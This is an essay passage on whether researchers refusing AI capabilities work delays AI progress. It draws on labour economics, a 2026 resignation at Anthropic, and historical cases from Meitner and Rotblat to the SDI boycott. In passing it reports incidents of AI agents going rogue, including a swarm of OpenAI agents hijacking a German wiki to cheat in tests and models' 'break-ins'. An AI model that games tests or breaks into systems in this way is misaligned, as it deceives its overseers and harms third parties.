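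### What the exponent might be

Economists have begun to study how AI research responds to labour, though none of their results can simply replace the assumed 0.4. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the standard result that a company spending efficiently hires until another dollar spent on researchers adds as much as another dollar spent on chips. For such a company, if salaries are a third of research spending, losing 1 per cent of the researchers cuts research effort by about a third of 1 per cent. They cite a 2024 estimate that salaries were around a third of the cost of training models.

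However, progress can grow more slowly than research effort, because people working on the same problems in parallel waste some of that effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this waste with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. With no such waste, progress would be proportional to effort, and the exponent on labour would be about a third. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, the exponent would be about a sixth.

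Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. They fitted two models to yearly data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with only 27 observations. When they counted raw computing power, researchers and computing looked like good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. (Anything above one means that a company can fairly easily use more of one to make up for less of the other.) When they instead counted the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, meaning that extra experiments could not make up for missing researchers.

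The difference matters little unless many researchers leave. If half of the researchers leave a lab that had spent a third of its research budget on salaries, research effort falls by about 18 per cent with an elasticity of 2.58. With an elasticity of zero, it falls by half, provided the lab had no researchers to spare beforehand. The data are not enough to determine which elasticity is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training did, and when they priced computing differently, their higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They also did not estimate how much progress responds to research effort.

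A thought experiment also suggests that losing many researchers would slow progress more than gaining many would speed it up. If a company had all of OpenAI's chips but its staff thought ten times more slowly, an exponent of 0.4 would imply that it progressed 2.5 times more slowly than OpenAI. Many people would expect a much larger slowdown, because the staff couldn't write code fast enough to keep the chips busy.

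OpenAI seems to have more experiments to run than computing power to run them. Most researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress was the time experiments take to run. One said that tasks were already waiting for computing power. If there is a queue, then when a researcher resigns, the chips run a colleague's experiment instead, and the lab loses only the difference in value between the two experiments.

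People in the field have also made rougher guesses. In *notfnofn's shortform*, a forum user asked how many researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of frontier progress over the next year. A quick calculation in the discussion suggested that a lab such as Anthropic would have to shrink from about 1,000 researchers to 66 chosen at random, which implies an exponent of about 0.26. Someone else guessed that losing the best 100 people across the leading companies would be enough. But with an exponent of 0.4, those 100 would have to be doing 82 per cent of the useful research, which is hard to believe in an industry with thousands of researchers.

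The table shows the time a lab of 1,000 would lose in a year under each exponent.

| Exponent | One average researcher | The same, with a replacement 80% as good | One researcher worth twenty | 100 average researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (the invented figure) | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 15 days |
| 1/3 (salary share, no duplication) | 2.9 hours | 35 minutes | 2.5 days | 13 days |
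| 0.26 (the forum calculation) | 2.3 hours | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 10 days |
| 1/6 (salary share, much duplication) | 1.5 hours | 18 minutes | 1.2 days | 6 days |

The assumed 0.4 is probably somewhat high, but even the lowest value in the table is within a factor of three of it. A researcher's ability and whether the lab can replace them matter more.

### Rival labs and the market for researchers

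A person who refuses because of extinction risk cares about when any lab first builds a dangerous system. If losing 100 researchers delays the leading lab by 15 days, but a rival is only 10 days behind, the first such system arrives at most 10 days later. If the researchers leave a lab that is not in the lead, the date may not change.

Labs also learn from one another, so it may be more realistic to treat their researchers as one large group. With five labs of 1,000 researchers each, one departure delays the whole field by 42 minutes a year, or about eight minutes if the replacement is 80 per cent as good. On the earlier assumptions for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, an hour's delay saves about 9,000 lives on average, so eight minutes would save about 1,200. Someone who accepts those assumptions can't dismiss the refusal as too small to matter, though a slightly more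 reckless replacement could cancel the benefit.

How easily labs replace people depends on how they hire. A lab with a fixed number of posts will fill a vacancy, but one that already hires everyone it considers good enough has no replacement available, so it loses all of the person's work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that elite researchers are hard to hire and almost as hard to keep, even when labs offer enormous pay and vast computing resources. This suggests that labs consider a few people very hard to replace.

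Researchers who leave a lab over catastrophic risk often move to another leading lab, in which case the field loses nobody. Refusing slows the field only if the person stops doing capabilities work altogether. If they do, the lab may hire a replacement from a rival, which then has to fill a post of its own. This can repeat across several companies before someone new enters the field, and only that newcomer reduces the field's loss. Comparing the person who leaves only with their direct replacement can therefore make a refusal look less effective than it is.

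### When AI does more of the research

AI systems can also replace a researcher who refuses. Whitfill and Wu consider a case where AI can do everything a human researcher does, so a lab's total labour is that of its people plus its AI copies. If the copies in the worked model do the work of another 9,000 researchers, a person who leaves takes away one ten-thousandth of the labour instead of one thousandth. The loss falls from 3.5 hours to 21 minutes, even if the lab hires no replacement.

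Labs seem to be shifting more of their coding to AI models. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If an engineer refuses to write routine training code, a model may write it the same day.

A researcher's refusal could matter more, for a while, if AI can't do their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into tasks that depend on one another, and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a project needs code, a training run and a decision about what to try next, and AI does everything except the decision. If decisions hold up the project, losing one of the few people who make them well can slow the lab more than it would have before AI did the rest. Their refusal may hardly matter once AI makes those decisions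 too.

AI might eventually help research enough to keep progress accelerating even if a lab added no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point further below 15 per cent, but they also think that gain is rising.

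If progress passed the threshold, a single researcher could do little to slow it by leaving. Earlier refusals would still have delayed it somewhat, but the acceleration would not lengthen that delay. A lab that starts accelerating three hours late, with the same staff and chips, reaches each later stage about three hours late. It may be much further behind a rival in capability during those three hours, but alignment researchers gain only three hours of extra time.

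### How much time a larger exit could buy

A safety researcher at OpenAI once proposed a pledge for safety staff that began with a promise not to work on capabilities. One person replied that safety staff help the labs' capabilities work anyway and should quit instead. Someone else answered with the replaceability argument, then extended it to a mass exit. This critic thought that if many worried people had left the field years earlier, the recent incidents with rogue agents would have happened about a year later, but at labs with hardly anyone left who cared about safety. In the critic's view, those labs would have disclosed less and would not have supported a pause or regulation.

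Assuming a one-year delay concedes a lot. If researchers had begun leaving six years earlier, progress would have had to run at five sixths of its normal speed throughout to end up one year behind. If that speed scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.4, 37 per cent of all researchers would have had to stay away for good, with nobody replacing them. Someone who expects alignment to take decades would think a year's delay well worth having.

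The critic expected much less from shaming researchers now, guessing that it would slow AI by 1 per cent and make the field 10 per cent less aware of the risk. In the worked model, 25 of every 1,000 researchers would have to leave to slow AI by 1 per cent, a delay of less than four days a year. But the two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The loss of awareness matters only if aware employees would have done something that less aware ones would not.

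The person who wanted safety staff to quit replied that the critic was making the wrong comparison, because someone who leaves a lab can spend the same effort opposing it from outside. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had done more good by quitting than he could have by staying. He also wanted society to discourage AI work more widely, as campaigners had done with nuclear power, through regulation and public opinion as well as individual choices. The critic accepted most of this and objected only to driving out the researchers who worry about the risk.

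The reply about working from outside is persuasive in the case of someone who can attract as much attention as Kokotajlo. A researcher who quietly resigns to work at a bank does nothing to oppose the lab, so the only effect they can count on is the hours in the table.

### The public effect of Coxon's resignation

The defender of the appeal to quit had also predicted that a strike by expensive AI researchers would cause a small media storm, and Jacob Coxon caused a large one on his own. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he gave interviews to CNN, the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED*. He told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He also said he had at first decided only to leave. If he had done only that, Anthropic would still have lost a researcher, but the public would probably never have heard of him.

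Giving up his shares made Coxon's warning easier to believe. Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which an employee who kept the shares couldn't say.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation, and Texas Public Radio credited him with prompting them. This is plausible, because executives can't easily ignore such a widely read warning from a former employee. But the timing doesn't prove it, since several other things could have led to the same calls.

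PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already said over the summer that they were pausing some evaluations because of their models' break-ins. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, Reuters revealed on the weekend before Coxon resigned that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a communally edited German website and used it to cheat in tests. People were also already arguing over the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Amodei used almost the same phrase as the letter's title. Coxon told CNN that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack were "warning shots" that made informal deals between American labs to slow down more thinkable.

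Dated drafts of Amodei's essay, or his own account of why he wrote it that week, would be much better evidence. Without either, the most reasonable guess is that the incidents made a statement of this kind likely, and that Coxon affected when it appeared and how many people noticed it.

Calling for a slower pace doesn't by itself slow development, and nobody has shown that any lab trained a model later because of Coxon. His warning did not keep investors away either, since Anthropic went public two months later.

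Even so, the public effect of a resignation could easily exceed the effect of the lost work. If a resignation has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a one-month pause across the industry, it delays the industry by 44 minutes on average. That is about five times the eight minutes that the field loses when a lab replaces an average researcher. But few people have Coxon's experience or timing, and the twentieth researcher to resign with the same message would probably get much less attention, unless all twenty left together.

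### Shutting down a whole company

A whole company could send a stronger signal than any employee. One proposal is for a frontier lab to close and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe and doesn't want to be responsible for killing everyone. Its supporters reject the usual excuse that someone else would build the technology instead. They think that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business for this reason, governments would have to take the danger seriously. Other labs that say they would like to slow down, but can't trust their rivals to do the same, would see that at least one company meant it. The proposal's author doubts that this would be enough to produce an agreement, but thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead with some safety research on the side.

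Sceptics expect most people to draw a different conclusion. If a small or struggling lab closed, the public might assume that it had run out of money and wanted a noble excuse, or that the AI boom was ending. A closure by OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder to explain away. Investors might also sue a lab that closed. Anthropic may have more freedom to close than an ordinary company because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit.

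Replaceability applies to companies too. When a lab closes, other companies can hire its researchers and buy its chips. If a rival with 1,000 researchers hired 500 of the closed lab's, the worked model implies it would progress about 18 per cent faster, even before buying any chips. New companies might also take the closed lab's place. Some people doubt this because the founders of today's labs believed in AGI when few others did, and such founders are rare. That argument is weaker now that AI is one of the largest businesses in the world.

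The closed lab also could do no more safety research. Supporters of the proposal think this would be a small loss, because much of that research can use existing models. They also suggest a version that avoids most of these problems, in which the company would stop building stronger models but stay open and spend all its remaining money on safety research and on helping companies and governments coordinate. It would keep its chips, and any staff willing to stay, away from rivals. Researchers who wanted to keep building stronger models would still leave for other labs, and they are probably the ones those labs would most like to hire.

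## Scientists who withdrew from weapons research

Governments have usually replaced scientists who refused to work on weapons. Some of those scientists still had an effect later, mostly through what they said in public, and several left accounts of why they refused and what they lost as a result.

### Refusing the atomic bomb

In the winter of 1938–39, the Austrian physicist Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus can split in two. During the war she was invited to join Frisch and a group of British scientists at Los Alamos, the main laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. She replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates the invitation to 1943, while the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1942. The later date is more likely because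 the British team only reached Los Alamos at the end of 1943.

She said little about her reasons in her reply. She had fled Nazi Germany and was working in Stockholm with poor equipment and few colleagues, so she was turning down a chance to work with some of the best physicists in the world. Her refusal doesn't seem to have slowed the project. She also seems to have thought the bomb might do some good. On 9 August 1945, the day of the attack on Nagasaki, she said in an NBC interview that she hoped it would help to finish "this awful war", according to Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner*. Someone who follows a rule against helping to build a weapon can consistently hope that the weapon will help end a war.

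Franco Rasetti had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome, where in 1934 their group found that slowing neutrons makes them far better at causing nuclear reactions, an effect that nuclear reactors depend on. By the war he was head of physics at Laval University in Quebec, and British scientists in Montreal offered him a job on the military use of nuclear energy, with a very attractive salary and a prominent position. The offer came in September 1942 according to uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, or in early 1943 according to Battimelli (2002), *Franco Rasetti*. Rasetti refused, even though he was an Italian citizen and therefore an enemy alien in Canada.

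Battimelli says Franco Rasetti objected to using science for destruction and also disliked large, controlled projects. Rasetti preferred to work alone, so he gave up less by refusing than a more sociable physicist would have. He stopped his research on neutrons, began studying fossils, and became one of the world's leading experts on trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures. He said he never regretted refusing.

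Even after refusing, he felt guilty about his earlier discoveries. In 1973, aged 72, he broke down and was heard in a psychiatric hospital in Florence crying out about the bomb. uniaktuell quotes him as saying that it would have been better never to have started the experiments in Rome, but that "it is impossible to stop the research", though he had refused to do weapons research himself.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

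Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the bomb project and later left it. He first told the story forty years afterwards, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). He writes that he had persuaded himself that Germany might build a bomb, and that only the ability to retaliate would stop it from using one. He never meant anyone to use the Allied bomb, even against Germany.

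The main part of the essay, which the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published as *Rotblat Account*, describes how this reason ceased to apply. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that this aim betrayed an ally. The Americans were also taking so long that he stopped believing the Germans could be first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave.

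Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wanted to know why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after testing it. Others meant to stay until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending it quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001), he added that they had come so far they were eager to finish.

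This is one man's recollection, partly of conversations he had long after the war, so it can't show how common each motive was. But waiting for the test was clearly a poor plan. The test took place on 16 July 1945, which left three weeks to debate whether to use the bomb before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

When Rotblat was leaving Los Alamos, its intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that agents had invented much of it, because they had given dates for conversations that never happened. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box containing all his research notes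 and letters disappeared from a train, and he never got it back.

His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. It is unlikely to have persuaded anyone else to leave, since his colleagues did not know why he left.

Rotblat had much more influence later. He moved into medical physics, where he was sure his work would help people, and campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that warned of nuclear war. Russell asked him to chair the press conference because reporters might ask technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. They expected the meeting to break up in disagreement, but they agreed to keep meeting, and the Pugwash conferences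 became a private channel between East and West. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Like Jacob Coxon, Rotblat was a more credible critic because he had done the work he criticised. This is a weak argument for joining and then leaving, because someone who joins can't know that they will later leave or that anyone will listen. Rotblat was not an absolute pacifist, and even after this experience he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

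### Hans Bethe joins despite his doubts

Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked him to come back and work on the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. Bethe refused because he had concluded, after talking with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, that even if their side won a war fought with such weapons, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve. In 1950 he publicly argued against the weapon.

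Bethe changed his mind after the Korean War broke out in the summer of 1950. He later testified that he had at first hoped to help prove a hydrogen bomb impossible, which would have been the safest result for everyone. But in 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable. Bethe assumed that Soviet physicists could find it too, and he spent much of 1952 working on the bomb at Los Alamos. The United States tested it that November.

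Bethe explained that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he thought he might be a force for disarmament if he was at Los Alamos. People who work on AI capabilities despite worrying about the risks now give similar explanations. Bethe added that he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

Bethe did become an influential voice for arms control. He advised President Eisenhower on a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. But Rotblat, who had left, was working towards the same treaty through Pugwash, and could speak privately to Soviet scientists. Bethe was also famous before he went back to Los Alamos, so he might have advised the president even if he had stayed away. An engineer without his standing can't expect to gain much influence over policy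 by helping to build the weapon.

### Norbert Wiener refuses to share a paper

A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the American government during World War II. Wiener refused and published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving someone scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not want to help.

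Wiener knew that his refusal would not keep the paper from the company, which could get it from the government. He called his protest "pro forma" and said he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question. He also said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Withholding work would have more effect, because nobody could get unpublished work from a government archive. Leo Szilard had also asked physicists to withhold results before the war, but he wanted to keep them from Germany, whereas Wiener was refusing his own country's arms industry.

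In *Pure Science* (1947), the Trotskyist writer Fenwick called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener also had little confidence in silence. In a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he says that scientists can't suppress the new science of automatic control, and that if the careful ones tried, they would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He hoped instead to make the public understand what was coming, and to keep his own work in fields far from war, such as physiology.

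The letter did Wiener little harm, since he had a secure job as a professor at MIT and an international reputation. A junior engineer at the aircraft company who refused to work on the missile would probably have had to find another employer.

### David Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The government called it the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but it was widely known as Star Wars. In 1985 the programme's office asked nine scientists to advise it on the computing, at $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One of them, David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for the US Navy for years, resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

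Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, says that he has no objection to weapons research in general. He thought that nobody could ever trust this particular software, for three main reasons:

1. Programmers could not know what the software had to do, because the enemy would choose the missiles and decoys and could change them on the day.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
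3. The war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes during it. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the Navy even flew programmers out to ships by helicopter.

Other experts disagreed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science makes any program impossible to verify, however complex. Charles Seitz stayed on the panel, which decided the software was feasible. In a debate at MIT, he argued that engineers could build a reliable system out of separate parts arranged in a hierarchy. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, sums up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks Seitz never answered the objection. When another panel member compared the system to the space shuttle, Parnas pointed out that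 a president can't ask the enemy to postpone a war the way NASA can postpone a launch.

Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts, but told Peace Magazine two years later that he had not. In the interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he also said that scientists had told him the programme was good for their laboratories, even though they knew the system Reagan had promised wasn't real. But he did not rule out working on weapons, because he thought refusing could sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies.

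Parnas's resignation received wide press coverage, and in December 1985 he told a congressional committee that the software could fail catastrophically. Nobody built the space-based system, but Parnas can't take much of the credit, because the project also faced enormous costs and other technical problems, and then the Cold War ended. Some of Reagan's supporters argue that the programme succeeded even though it didn't work, because the Soviet Union damaged itself trying to respond.

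### A boycott with 6,500 signatures

Around the time Parnas resigned, many more scientists pledged to refuse SDI funding. In June 1985, physicists at Cornell began asking university scientists to sign a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and colleagues at the University of Illinois joined them. According to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* later put the total at nearly 7,000 signatories, including 21 Nobel laureates.

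The organisers wanted to withhold approval as well as labour. David Mermin of Cornell argued that Congress would see every application for the money as a scientific endorsement of the plan, whatever disclaimers the applicant attached.

The boycott failed to deprive the programme of researchers. The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reports that the programme's university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10 per cent of them. Nine out of ten applicants would have had to withdraw before any of that money went unspent. The boycott might have lowered the quality of the proposals, but a Pentagon scientist, who had an obvious interest in playing it down, said that most signers worked in irrelevant fields.

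Many physicists who disliked Star Wars still supported basic research on it. In a poll of 549 physicists, 54 per cent called the programme a step in the wrong direction and 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, so at least 31 per cent held both views. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina objected to putting pressure on colleagues, although he had deep doubts about the programme himself.

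The boycott may have had more effect in Congress. Legislators regularly gave the programme less money than Reagan requested, but they had started doing so before the pledge. The signatures at least made it harder for officials to claim that scientists supported the plan.

Signers risked losing research funding. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate that he was not interested in funding people who were outspoken against the department's aims, even for basic research. The risk was greater for scientists at industrial and government laboratories, who had little control over where their funding came from. For some of them, according to Physics Today, a pledge could amount to a promise to resign. Scientists at these laboratories instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit the programme to exploratory research. Employees of AI labs are in much the same position, and they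 too have found it easier to sign letters than to refuse work.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rotblat worked for an army in wartime, and security officers could forbid him to explain why he was leaving. Coxon worked for a private company and could tell millions of people his reasons, but he gave up shares, which no physicist at Los Alamos had to consider. A wartime scientist could believe that an elected government had the right to decide how to use the bomb, while someone who builds models for a company can't say that voters chose the project. The boycotters could also ask Congress to cut the budget, whereas AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers.

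By the end of 1944, Rotblat knew that Germany was out of the race to build an atomic bomb, and he later came to believe, according to Physics Today, that it had practically given up by 1942. AI labs have much better evidence that their rivals are real, because those rivals keep releasing strong models. A researcher who joined one lab to keep a more reckless one from winning is therefore unlikely to lose that reason for staying, as Rotblat did.

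An atomic bomb kills people when somebody decides to use it, so Rotblat's generation could still work to prevent its use after 1945. Governments have so far avoided a nuclear war, partly through treaties. If the danger from a superhuman AI system is that its makers lose control of it, nobody could build it first and argue about its use afterwards, as Rotblat's colleagues planned to do with the bomb. That makes it more important for a refusal to come before the system is built. It may also make it easier for governments to agree not to build one, because they have little to gain from a weapon they can't control.

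By August 1945 nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, but experts still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Parnas's case is closer to that of AI in this respect, since he and Seitz had similar expertise and reached opposite conclusions. Parnas argued that people should not rely on a system they could not test under the conditions that mattered. Someone who refuses capabilities work can say the same about a superhuman system without estimating the risk of extinction, which avoids the complaint that such estimates are guesswork. However, companies test and correct their models in everyday use, so Parnas's argument applies only to situations they can't safely test, such as one in which a model has a real chance to seize power.

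AI researchers have drawn different lessons from this history. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done his work. He used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, but he has stopped. The newspaper also reported that year that some Anthropic employees compared themselves to Oppenheimer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a lesson nearly opposite to Rotblat's in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects the American government to run a Manhattan Project for AI, and he wants labs to guard their secrets as the physicists did.

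The most reliable lesson for someone who refuses today is probably that they should make their reasons public. Rotblat left silently and had no effect until he began to campaign, while Parnas published his reasons at once and soon explained them to Congress. The Star Wars boycott shows that thousands of people can refuse without causing a shortage if thousands of others want the money. AI labs also attract far more applicants than they hire, but they depend more on a few exceptional researchers than the Star Wars programme did on its university grants.

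The surviving stories may make refusal look safer and more effective than it usually is. Meitner, Bethe and Wiener were already eminent, Rasetti became a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Rotblat won a Nobel Prize. Few people have heard of the 2,800 graduate students who signed the pledge, and nobody seems to have recorded what happened to their careers. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds, but Rotblat's official reason for leaving was worry about his wife. If another physicist left on moral grounds, gave a similar excuse and never wrote about it, historians would have no way of knowing.

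## How labs treat staff who will do only safety work

Safety researchers who refuse capabilities work depend largely on their employer's goodwill. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any rule that lets an employee decline a project because it would make models more capable, so an engineer who objects to pretraining has to ask a manager. By contrast, doctors in Britain who object to abortion have a legal right not to take part in one, except in an emergency.

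Labs have written more about raising concerns than about refusing work. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI answered critics on its staff by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. An employee could use the hotline to report that a training run was dangerous, but would still have to work on that run. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office asked whether OpenAI followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers.

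The law gives little protection to employees who refuse to work on capabilities. Since January 2026, California has protected certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate it. The state also protects employees who refuse to break the law. But training a more capable model is legal, so neither rule protects someone who refuses to help with it.

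Job descriptions are vague about what a safety researcher will do. An OpenAI advertisement that Raemon and Conor Barnes argued over in 2024 sought people to write fast training code and run experiments to find out "which changes are real improvements". Those tasks would suit almost any research team. An applicant who wants a safety-only role could ask the future manager to confirm the limits in an email. The email might not bind the company, especially if the manager left, but the employee could point to it later.

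### Informal arrangements

The easiest way to avoid capabilities work is to join a safety team. Some people transfer later. Jacob Coxon, for example, moved from pretraining to safety research at Anthropic a week before he resigned. Others agree on limits with their manager. One OpenAI researcher has written that they were committed from their first day to avoiding anything harmful, including capabilities work, and that this caused no trouble. But the researcher thought their experience was unusual, because they already had a reputation in machine learning and a very relaxed first manager, and OpenAI's culture was different then.

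In the 2024 dispute over the job board, one participant claimed that people who joined OpenAI to work on catastrophic misalignment had basically never ended up on product or capabilities teams against their will. Even some severe critics of the labs don't dispute this. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that helping frontier research is probably one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. But it objects to safety work at labs because most of it makes further scaling possible or excuses it, not because a lab will force safety staff to work on capabilities.

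Nobody has published a count of safety researchers transferred to capabilities work, and one who quietly resigned to avoid a transfer would be easy to miss. Remmelt Ellen's rumour about DeepMind's safety staff working on Gemini suggests that such transfers happen, but he couldn't confirm it.

Another participant in the job-board dispute also doubted that OpenAI would openly order a dedicated safety researcher to work on capabilities, but thought the company could get much the same result in small steps. The participant compared this to a person who stands too close and steps forward whenever you back away, so that you have to accept the distance they choose, leave, or confront them. A researcher under this kind of pressure stops asking how much a project is likely to help safety and asks only whether she is sure it never will, which she can almost never be.

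For example, a manager might ask an employee who does only safety work to help fix a training run because the safety team will use the resulting model too. The reason is true, and refusing would seem petty. If she accepts three such requests a year, and each adds a permanent half-day of work a week, they will take up three days of her five-day week after two years, although nobody has transferred her and she may still have "safety" in her job title. The participant also wondered how many times an entry-level engineer could say no before the company fired them.

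### Two teams that OpenAI closed

A lab can also keep safety researchers on staff without giving them what they need. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise was less generous than it sounded because it did not cover chips that OpenAI acquired later. If the company's computing power doubled every year and the team's stayed the same, the team's share would fall from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent in three years.

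The team didn't receive even that. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI then shut the team down and said it was spreading the members across its other research. Ten people outside administration and communications had contributed to a December 2023 post announcing the team's grants for outside researchers. When the team closed, only three of them were still at OpenAI.

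In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team, which it had formed in 2024. It made the team's head, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist and moved the other members elsewhere in the company. Despite its name, the team mainly helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission, so its closure is weaker evidence about the company's support for technical alignment research.

Neither closure shows that OpenAI forced anyone to work on capabilities. Companies often reorganise, and OpenAI kept employing alignment researchers. But Superalignment shows why the claim about transfers is only partly reassuring. Alignment researchers can keep the right to refuse capabilities work and still lose the chance to do much safety work. Without enough chips, they can't run large experiments, and if they join another team, their manager may judge them by that team's goals.

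Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. An offer from a rival lab probably protects someone as well known as he was better than any policy would.

### Staying, refusing and waiting to be fired

Around the time Coxon resigned in September 2026, a LessWrong post urged worried employees to stay, openly refuse to do harmful work, and let the company decide whether to fire them, instead of resigning as he did. It advised employees who can't tell whether their own task is harmful, but think the company as a whole does harm, to stop working altogether until the company changes, for example by halting its training runs.

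The proposal's author expected a dismissal to attract more attention than a resignation, with headlines such as "They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities". Many talented people work at the labs because the leaders seem thoughtful and sincere. If those leaders fired a respected colleague for following his conscience, the rest of the team would trust them less, and so might investors. The author therefore thought managers would negotiate before firing anyone, and that other employees would learn that they could refuse too. Refusing daily would also show more commitment than resigning once.

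Several readers replied that the lab would probably sideline such a person instead. It can easily afford another salary, so it could avoid creating a martyr by giving them an unimportant job and leaving them out of decisions. It could then wait until they made an embarrassing mistake and fire them for that. Someone who resigns can choose the moment and arrange an interview beforehand, as one reader thought Coxon must have done to get into the *Wall Street Journal*.

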